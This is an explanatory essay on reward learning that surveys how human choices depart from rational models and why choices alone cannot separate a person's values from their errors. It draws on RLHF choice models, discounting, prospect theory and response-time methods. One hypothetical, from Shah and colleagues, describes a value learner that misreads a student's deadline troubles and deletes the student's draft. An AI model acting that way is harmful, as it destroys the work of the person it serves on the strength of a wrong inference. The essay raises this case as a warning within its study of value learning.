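# Using adaptive experiments to learn how human feedback departs from rational choice

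## Values, choices and the ways people err

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from feedback such as choices, ratings or demonstrations. The inference depends on a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice from the person's values and the available options. People err, and if the choice model leaves out their errors, the system will infer the wrong values. Cognitive psychologists have spent decades testing rival choice models, and some now use adaptive experiments, which choose each question based on the answers so far. In one type, adaptive design optimization, a computer calculates how much the answer to each available question should reduce uncertainty about the rival models, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

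Two choices about money illustrate the difficulty: $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) notes that people typically pick the $110 in the second choice, but once the 30 days have passed, they sometimes take the $100.

Suppose a person answers the first question by taking the $100. At least four explanations fit.

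The person may simply be impatient. A value is a number for each outcome that represents how much a person wants it. Someone who would gladly give up $10 to get the money a day sooner makes no mistake by choosing the earlier payment. But they should then be just as impatient in the second question, which also offers $10 for waiting a day.

Or the person is drawn to immediate rewards. In a calm moment they would say that $110 is worth a day's wait, and they plan that way for next month, but they take the smaller sum whenever they can have it right away. That would be a bias, which is a departure from the person's values that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions.

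Someone else may ignore the amounts and take whichever payment comes first. This is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. On these two questions, someone following the rule would choose $100 both times, just as a steadily impatient person would. Offering $100 today or $1,000 tomorrow would distinguish the two, because someone following the rule would still take the $100 and an impatient person almost certainly would not.

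The person may also prefer the $110 but choose the $100 by chance, because they misread the screen or wavered between the two. Noise is random variation like this, with no consistent direction, and it is common in laboratory data. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students value the same six gambles in sessions several days apart, and the valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average from one session to the next.

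A system that managed this person's savings would have to act differently in each case. It should pay the impatient person at once. It might offer the person with the bias a way to lock the money up overnight, and print the amounts in larger type for the person who ignores them. If the choice was a slip, it only needs to ask again. Shah and colleagues give an example of how a wrong reading can do harm. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway because the student misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that attributed the late nights to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

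People can also find it hard to tell a bias from a value. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, quotes the AI researcher Owain Evans on someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. The behaviour could reflect a bias, or the person could value living for the moment, and there are proofs that no number of choices can settle such a question without further assumptions.

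### How a reward learner reads a choice

Most reward learning starts from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for language models, raters see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that gives every response a number, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The fitting step normally assumes the noisy-rational model, which also goes by the names Boltzmann-rational and, for pairs, Bradley-Terry:

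P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the numbers the learner uses to represent the person's values, and β is the rationality parameter, which says how closely choices follow values. If a person does not mind waiting and one unit of reward stands for $10, then $110 tomorrow is worth 11 and $100 today is worth 10. With β = 0, the person picks at random and takes the $100 half the time. With β = 1, they take it 27% of the time, and with β = 3, less than 5%. If the later payment is $150, they make this mistake less than 1% of the time even with β = 1.

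In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) thinks this last property, that people make more mistakes when the options' rewards are closer, probably explains the model's empirical success, and describes the model as the dominant one for the safety training of large language models. Because β appears only multiplied by the reward gap, a learner can fix β at 1 and include its scale in the rewards, as Freedman does.

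Learning runs the formula in reverse, searching for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If a person takes the $100 today in 73 out of 100 repeats, the best fit with β = 1 gives it a reward one unit higher than the $110 tomorrow, whatever the reason for those choices. For any β above zero, a person in the model chooses the better option more than half the time. If someone usually picks the worse option, the fit therefore gives that option the higher reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict the smoking well and still get this person's values wrong.

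Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object on similar grounds to a single fixed β, which treats every departure from the rewards as uniform random noise. They lower β for any comparison that a language model rates as likely to reflect a bias, so that the comparison counts for less. Any remaining weight still shifts the learned rewards in the wrong direction.

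Reward learners can also learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and the learner looks for rewards under which the person's actions would make sense. The noisy-rational assumption still applies, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the total reward that the person can expect from it). But a demonstration involves planning ahead, which gives people more chances to make mistakes in acting on their values. The planner is the process, including these mistakes, that turns a person's values into behaviour.

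Evans and colleagues show how a wrong assumption about the planner can distort the inferred preferences. In their example, an agent walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat, and over three outings it ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that doesn't allow for temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. If the learner does allow for temptation, it gives a probability of only 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That probability rises if the learner starts by assuming that heavy noise is less likely, so the inferred preference still depends on the assumption about noise.

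### Choices over time

Economists' benchmark for consistent impatience is exponential discounting, in which an amount A after a delay of D days has the present value

V = A · exp(−δD)

Exponential discounting reduces a payment's value by the same percentage for each day of delay, so adding 30 days to both payments cannot change their order. To prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, a person needs a discount rate δ above about 0.095 a day, and at that rate a million dollars due in a year is worth far less than a cent now. A person with rent due tonight might well take the $100 once, but it is hard to believe that such a rate describes anyone's lasting values.

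Hyperbolic discounting replaces the constant percentage with one that falls as the delay grows:

V = A / (1 + kD)

With k = 0.2, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67 today, so the person prefers $100 today. If both payments are 30 days later, the $100 is worth $14.29 today and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the day comes, the person prefers the $100 again. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive agent, which expects to stick to its plan, from a sophisticated one, which expects to change its mind and may take a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop.

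Economists often use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every delayed reward by one extra factor for present bias and then discounts exponentially. (They also call this factor β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated the factor at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. At 0.938, $110 tomorrow is still worth about $103 today, so average present bias over money is too weak, on its own, to explain why anyone takes $100 today instead, though a factor of 0.750 would be enough.

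Evidence for the reversal depends a good deal on how experimenters look for it. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) cites an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82% of people chose a smaller payment over a larger one four weeks later when the smaller was immediate, but only 37% did so when it was 26 weeks away. People gave all those answers at one time, and such a pattern can have rational causes. For example, someone who thinks a promised payment has less than a 91% chance of arriving has good reason to take $100 in cash over a promise of $110, and to take the $110 when both are promises.

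Read and colleagues followed the same people over several weeks instead. In their first experiment, 44 changes of mind went towards the sooner payment and 42 towards the later one; in the second, the counts were 19 and 20. The sums were small, around £20 or $20, but if people generally favoured the present, more of the changes should have gone towards the sooner payment. An earlier study of snacks, which they also report, did find a strong shift of this kind, with people who had planned to eat fruit switching to junk food when the time came. Appetite may therefore explain some of the effect that the hyperbolic formula attributes to time.

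Mistakes in arithmetic may also explain some apparent present bias. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value payments with no delay, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%. The answers had much the same hyperbolic shape as answers about delayed payments, and standard methods would have estimated a present-bias factor of 0.85 from them, although every departure from the exponential answer was a mistake that cost the participants money. Estimates from questions that push both payments back by the same delay, as the second money question does, did not have this distortion.

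Even so, the anomalies are not rare. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people hypothetical choices and found present bias in all 61 countries they covered. Their questionnaire was itself adaptive in a simple way. An American who preferred $500 now to $550 in a year was next offered $600 in a year, then $750 if they still preferred the $500.

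### Choices under risk

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman give one function for amounts, which people judge as gains or losses from where they stand, and another for probabilities:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The numbers are medians from their 25 students. The factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The median student would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $202. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found a slightly lower mean of 1.955 across 607 estimates. The second function, probability weighting, inflates small chances and deflates large ones. For gains, a 1% chance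 counts as about 5.5% and a 90% chance as about 71%.

It is debatable whether loss aversion is an error. If losing $100 would hurt someone as much as winning $200 would please them, the extra weight on losses belongs among their values. If they would forget the loss by evening, they have mispredicted their feelings, and the extra weight belongs in the planner. Probability weighting is harder to defend as a value, since a 1% chance pays off one time in a hundred however likely it feels. Anyone who builds a reward learner on prospect theory has to decide whether to treat each as a value or an error.

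### Shortcuts and the other options on the table

Some rules don't weigh attributes against each other. "Take the larger amount" picks the $110 in both money questions, whatever the dates. Someone using a lexicographic rule ranks the attributes, decides on the first one where the options differ by enough to matter, and ignores the rest. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, derives a test from the implication that once the top attribute has decided a choice, no change in the others can overturn it. Rules of this kind can mimic a bias. "If one payment comes today, take it; otherwise take the larger" picks $100 and then $110, the same reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts, although the rule has no discount curve.

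Some evidence suggests that people do choose between payments by comparing them directly. In *Money Earlier or Later?*, Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 online participants 25 hypothetical choices each, fitted several models to three quarters of the data and predicted the rest. Models based on comparing amount with amount and delay with delay predicted choices more accurately than exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The most accurate model adds up the absolute and percentage differences in money and in time. In their worked example, it gives a 68% chance of choosing $20 tomorrow over $10 today, and 72% when both payments are delayed by ten days, because one day is a smaller fraction of a longer wait. This model uses all the available information, but Ericson and colleagues allow that it may average over people who each rely on only one or two of the comparisons.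 If so, a discount rate inferred from those people's choices would not measure anything they want.

Context effects, in which adding an option changes the choice between two others, conflict more directly with the noisy-rational model. In that model, the probability of choosing each option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The odds of A against B are therefore exp(β(r(A) − r(B))), which no other option can change. If the second money question also offered $105 in 35 days, hardly anyone should want it, because $110 in 31 days is more money sooner. If adding it still moves people from the $100 to the $110, it has worked as a decoy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists decoy effects among the influences on the preferences people report. When a rater ranks several responses side by side, an inferior near-copy of one could make the original look better,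 and the learner would attribute that effect to reward.

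## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Even if the noisy-rational model were exactly right, choices would not show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In that model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is β(r(A) − r(B)). Multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves it unchanged:

(β/c) · (c·r(A) − c·r(B)) = β(r(A) − r(B))

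The person who takes the $100 today in 73 of 100 repeats could have a β of 1 and a reward gap of 1. They could also have a β of 0.1 and a gap of 10, meaning they care a lot but choose carelessly, or a β of 10 and a gap of 0.1, meaning they barely care but choose very precisely. The product of β and the gap is 1 in all three cases, and more repeats would only give a more exact estimate of that product.

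Fixing β at 1, as developers usually do, is therefore only a convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β instead requires a calibration reward function, in effect rewards whose scale the learner already knows. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a person's choices between texts to estimate the weight that person gives each of several quality scores. They remove the ambiguity by making the weights add up to one.

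Fixing β at 1 does no harm for one person whose noise never varies, because rescaling the rewards does not change their order. But it can distort comparisons between people. If two raters both pick response A 73% of the time, but one cares ten times as much and is ten times as noisy, a learner that fixes β at 1 will count their preferences equally.

When choices unfold over time, they leave even more about a person undetermined. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the values of actions. Without further restrictions, they cannot determine a person's rewards, discounting and beliefs about what will happen next.

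c has to be positive only because the model rules out a negative β. A person with a β of −1 would usually choose the option they want less. If they preferred the $110 by one unit, they would also take the $100 in 73% of repeats. This is implausible for ordinary savers, but their choices alone cannot rule it out.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person when p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

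They then assume that the learner knows π perfectly. It can already predict every choice the person would make, so no further question about choices, however well chosen, could teach it anything. It only has to split π into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with π, because for any π and R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives.

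An economist might say that someone who takes the $100 in the first money question and the $110 in the second wants the larger sum both times but has a present bias. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three rival explanations that fit any behaviour, and they show that reversing the signs of both planner and reward in any explanation that fits gives another that also fits. The table applies these results to the two questions, listing the reward for the sooner payment first.

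| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Rewards, payment today or tomorrow | Rewards, payment in 30 or 31 days | What a system serving these rewards would pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Takes any payment due today, otherwise the higher reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Later, later |
| Indifferent planner | Makes the observed choices whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner | Takes the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Sooner, later |
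| Greedy planner, negated | Takes the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Later, sooner |
| Present bias, negated | Takes any payment due today, otherwise the lower reward | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Sooner, sooner |

All five explanations predict both choices perfectly. But each of the four possible pairs of answers we could give to the two questions on the person's behalf follows from at least one explanation.

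A learner that settled on the greedy explanation would copy the person, because that explanation assigns reward to whatever the person does. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described this trap two years earlier in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

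In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate them. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He thinks a simple one is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

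Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify how badly a learner could do, using a regret bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Everitt and colleagues pair each reward function with its mirror image, which is high wherever the original is low. The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it has to act the same way, and it loses under one reward function whatever it gains under the other.

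Suppose a system picks the sooner payment with probability q, and one of the two payments is worth 1 to the person and the other 0. The system's expected regret is 1 − q if the sooner payment is the good one and q if the later payment is. At least one of those numbers is 0.5 or more, and the worst possible regret is 1. So no strategy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret, and tossing a coin achieves exactly half. This bound limits only what a system can guarantee, so one that happened to guess the right reward function would have no regret.

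### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Most impossibility results of this type stop being a serious obstacle once the learner can do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that preferring simplicity does not help separate values from errors. Their paper was accepted at NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, where a reviewer of an earlier draft thought the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and saw the argument about simplicity as the main contribution.

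An explanation's complexity here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate π by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes hardly any extra code, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The indifferent pair is π plus a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs π, a rule that gives a reward of 1 for doing what π does, and a routine that picks the largest number. Both are within a few lines of the minimum. Negation adds only a couple of minus signs, so even the most sensible explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length with the opposite values.

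Counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three constructed pairs, but a mixture could still meet the requirement, for example by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the economist's account of the person is the single character 0 and every rival account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which converting one explanation into another takes little extra code. The reviewer complained that the draft set no upper bound on the amount of extra code, and that a large bound would make the result unimpressive.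 This seems a fair criticism of the formal result, but it offers little help to a reward learner, because whoever designed the special language would need to know the right explanation before giving it a short name. In ordinary languages, replacing "largest" with "smallest" barely changes a program's length.

The argument has a bigger gap. The proofs show that the strange pairs are almost as short as the shortest explanation, but not that the sensible pair is longer. If people pursue some set of values through a flawed planner, the sensible pair might be the shortest program for their behaviour. The strange pairs, which have to contain π, would then be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer would start out about a thousand times less probable.

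Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that the sensible pair is much longer. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to take sides where people disagree about what is rational, and thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple recipe. These are good reasons to expect the sensible pair to be complicated, but they are weaker evidence that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains, and the case against simplicity depends on that comparison.

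### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it cannot deduce from behaviour. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines them as anything that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour equally well. Full rationality is one such assumption, and so is the noisy-rational model's requirement that β not be negative. Shah and colleagues make weaker assumptions, such as that people are close to noisy-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree.

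A normative assumption can be much simpler than the values it picks out. The post describes a short program that inspects an agent's code. If the program finds one component that scores histories and another that consults those scores to choose actions, it reports the scores as the agent's reward. This method uses information beyond the agent's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to explain why such information could help.

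Alice has a full house in poker, which only an unlikely hand could beat, and she calls even though Bob has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which one is right, provided that a variable labelled as her cards really represented her cards. A brain has no labels, so someone would first have to work out what its parts represent.

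The learner could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. But their answers are more behaviour that the learner has to interpret, and they are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side.

Economists had met the same problem earlier. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show that choices cannot reveal well-being even if people never make mistakes. Their example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but who would be happiest if death were the only option. This is logically consistent because people can care about which options they had as well as what they got. Letting the person choose whether to have the cake option does not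 help, because that choice also gives them a way to avoid death, so we can reject the story only by appealing to common sense.

Kőszegi and Rabin then show that a mild assumption can be enough to identify an error from choices. Suppose a person has just seen a coin land heads three times. They choose a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, but they would make the opposite choice if they had seen no flips. If money is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must believe that the three heads made tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

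The same person, again after three heads, prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. They are giving up a piece of fruit to have oranges on tails, which they wrongly think more likely, so they must like oranges better. We can infer this preference because we already identified their mistake using the assumption about money.

This suggests a second objection to the impossibility result, which is that real planners are nothing like the arbitrary ones in the proof. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin stress that people's mistakes are systematic and that their behavior is strongly associated with their goals. In *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (2017), the pseudonymous writer orthonormal similarly sees some hope in the fact that selection for performance has at least partly shaped human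 decision processes.

That is a good reason to dismiss the negated planners, since someone who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would do badly in life. But it is an assumption about the planner, which is what the theorem shows we need in addition to choices. It also doesn't settle harder cases, such as the greedy explanation of the two money questions, which involves no errors. In that explanation, a competent person values having money today and does not mind waiting a day next month.

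### Which departures count as errors

Prelec points out in *The Probability Weighting Function* that overweighting small probabilities makes lottery tickets attractive and rare losses more aversive. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a person would take a 1% chance of $100 over a sure $3, although the gamble pays only $1 on average. A learner could treat this choice as an error and turn down the gamble on the person's behalf, or it could conclude that the person enjoys hoping for a win and accept it. Kőszegi and Rabin observe that a fully rational model with suitable tastes can reproduce any pattern that a theory of mistakes predicts. For bets on coin flips, they favour the theory of mistakes because it predicts behaviour in new situations in advance, while the rational model needs a peculiar taste for betting on tails after heads.

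Some experimenters have tried to decide such cases by removing the risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. A mirror pays a known amount, so neither hope of winning nor fear of losing should affect how people value it. People nevertheless showed apparent probability weighting and loss aversion in the riskless tasks, often as strongly as with lotteries, and those who showed these patterns in one kind of task tended to show them in the other. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour comes from mistakes people make on complex problems. If so, a reward learner should assign both patterns to the planner.

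*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* re-analyses the data and attributes the match to the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the behaviour is irrational but argues that the results support probability weighting and loss aversion, which complexity helps to explain.

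The most extensive test so far gives little reason to trust any one method of spotting errors. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The experiments looked at aversion to small risks and at the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two gambles when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Checking whether people had misunderstood the problem gave no grounds for calling either pattern an error. Comparing risky choices with similar riskless ones, as Oprea did, implied that both patterns were errors. Measuring how confident people felt suggested that the choices without these patterns were the errors.

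Bernheim and colleagues found that both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks once people understood that no risk was involved, which undercuts Oprea's inference. But the check for misunderstandings also missed a substantial share of the riskless choices that were objectively wrong, so it may not mean much that the risky choices passed it. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood their options and chose the best one by their own standards should have had different standards.

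A person may also have no single set of values to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences that the person would have acted on with undistorted reasoning. Orthonormal's toy agent, for example, has three rankings of the possible outcomes. It takes an action if at least two rankings favour it over all the others, and otherwise acts at random. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No single ranking could produce those choices, and calling one of them a mistake would be arbitrary. A learner could still meet a more modest standard that orthonormal suggests, which is never to bring about an outcome when it could have brought about one that all three rankings place higher.

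## What known stakes, response times and interventions can identify

Experimental economists avoid much of this problem by setting the values themselves. In an induced-value experiment, the experimenter tells participants in advance what each outcome will pay, so an otherwise worthless token is worth $2 to whoever ends up with it. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the wider economy. Because the experimenter knows what every choice is worth, a choice that earns less than an available alternative counts as an error.

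This works only if participants understand how their choices affect their earnings, and if those earnings outweigh anything else they care about in the experiment, such as boredom and the effort of thinking. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, calls such conditions auxiliary hypotheses and points out that every experiment depends on some. A participant who passes up a dollar may have reasoned badly, but they may also have found the instructions unclear or thought a dollar was not worth the trouble.

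Known payoffs can set the scale of a person's utilities, which choices alone don't determine. Suppose option A pays $1 more than option B and a participant picks A in 73% of repeats. The log odds are 1, so this person's β is 1 per dollar. If they then prefer one written answer to another 88% of the time, the log odds are 2, and the preferred answer is worth $2 more to them. This assumes they judge answers as carefully as payments. If their β for answers were 2, the preferred answer would be worth only $1 more.

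A learner that carries errors over in this way assumes the person has the same planner in both tasks. Smith wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted in The Decision Lab's *Vernon Smith*, that laboratory findings also apply outside the laboratory "where similar ceteris paribus conditions prevail". For a reward learner, this means the error should come from something the two tasks share, and the stakes, difficulty and time pressure should be similar. The mistakes that Enke and colleagues found with "shrunk" payments may plausibly carry over to delayed payments, because valuing those involves much the same arithmetic. Nothing in a task about tokens resembles the temptation of a doughnut shop, so a learner that had studied only token tasks would never see the error that temptation causes, and would later mistake it for a value.

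It can be hard to tell whether an error has carried over from one task to another, because the same pattern may appear in both for different reasons, as the dispute over Oprea's riskless versions of lotteries shows.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that this regularity can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. In their model, the difference in utility between options x and y varies between occasions, and the person chooses x whenever the difference favours it. The learner wants to know which option has the higher utility on average. From choices alone, the learner can estimate how often the difference favours x but not by how much, and so cannot infer anything about the average without further assumptions.

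In one example, a person whose taste for risk varies repeatedly chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. They take the sure dollar 60% of the time. But when they prefer the dollar, its utility is at most 0.83 units higher than the gamble's, and when they prefer the gamble, its utility is up to 2.31 units higher than the dollar's. On average, the gamble's utility is 0.05 units higher. A learner that assumed symmetric noise, as the noisy-rational model does, would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the dollar on average.

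Response times would reveal the asymmetry. If larger differences always lead to faster choices, about the fastest fifth of this person's choices will all be for the gamble. The theorem turns this idea into a condition. Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that the person makes within time t. Then x has at least as high an average utility as y if

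p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every t

This means that x has to be chosen at least as often as y among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every deadline. Each deadline corresponds to some size of utility difference, c, because the person chooses within the deadline only when the difference is larger than c in one direction or the other. If x meets the condition at every deadline, a difference of more than c in favour of x is always at least as likely as one of more than c in favour of y, so the average difference cannot favour y.

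In the example, the gamble leads at early deadlines and the dollar leads at late ones, so neither meets the condition and the learner draws no conclusion rather than a wrong one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that the condition always identifies the preferred option when the noise is symmetric, even if response times contain some unrelated noise.

If the learner assumes symmetric noise, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Someone who slowly picks a beach holiday over a city break, but quickly picks it over a cruise, probably prefers the city break to the cruise, because a slower choice suggests that the two options are closer in value. Average response times can mislead, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which percentile to compare instead.

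Most later work uses the drift-diffusion model, psychologists' standard account of how long choices take. It treats a choice as a running tally of evidence. The tally drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in utility, with random jitter on top, and the person chooses when it reaches b or −b. A cautious person has a larger b. The probability of choosing the better option and the average response time are

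P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

T = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the noisy-rational model with β = 2b. The second can separate the three people who take the $100 today in 73 of 100 repeats, whose values of β are 0.1, 1 and 10 and whose reward gaps are 10, 1 and 0.1. All three have the same bv, but b/v differs, and their average response times are in the ratio 1 to 100 to 10,000. The person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly is by far the quickest.

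Multiplying the drift, the boundary and the jitter by the same number changes neither choices nor response times, so their units still depend on an assumption. To compare people, a learner has to assume that the jitter is equally large for everyone.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply the model to anonymous raters who may each answer only one question. They prove that if all raters share the same boundary b, response times and choices together identify the raters' average preference, which choices alone cannot do. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the target, it scored about 0.998, and the standard method scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and because the target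 came from noisy-rational fits to each person's choices, the test could not show whether their impatience reflected their values or a bias.

A shared boundary is a strong assumption, since some raters are naturally quick and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It compares response times only within a group where speed should mean the same thing, such as one rater's answers, and uses only the order of those times. In tests with simulated response times, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times are scarce because the standard datasets for training language models on preferences do not record them.

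These methods help separate values from noise, but they help much less in separating values from biases. If the thought of cash today makes someone grab the $100 at once, the quick choice will look like a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that such impulses are a complication.

### People who are still learning

Some errors fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying different film genres.

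Suppose only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by treating the viewer's latest choice as the best one. But it cannot learn how the other genres compare. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike everything else, or like all genres equally and have no reason to switch.

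The observer can learn more if the viewer chooses noisily with a known β and their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. If a viewer with a β of 1 settles into watching thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%, each genre is worth about one unit more to them than the next. The noise helps because how often people pick an inferior option shows how inferior it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error then shrinks towards zero, as long as the viewer keeps choosing every genre often enough. This result depends on the viewer's estimates becoming accurate, which some biases prevent.

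### A user who misperceives outcomes

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn sensibly from outcomes they misperceive. It models their choices as a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. For example, a student might pick a study method every evening, while an AI tutor sees which method the student picks but not how well it works.

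The student's belief about each method is a Beta(A, B) distribution, with an average of A / (A + B). Every success the student perceives adds 1 to A, and every failure adds 1 to B. To choose, the student draws a success rate at random from each belief and uses the method with the highest draw. This rule, Thompson sampling, leads an unbiased student to try uncertain methods for a while and then settle on a good one.

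A biased student follows the same rules without realising that some of the outcomes they perceive are wrong. The simplest case is a static bias, which does not depend on what the student expects. The student perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If a method's true success rate is μ, the rate the student perceives is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

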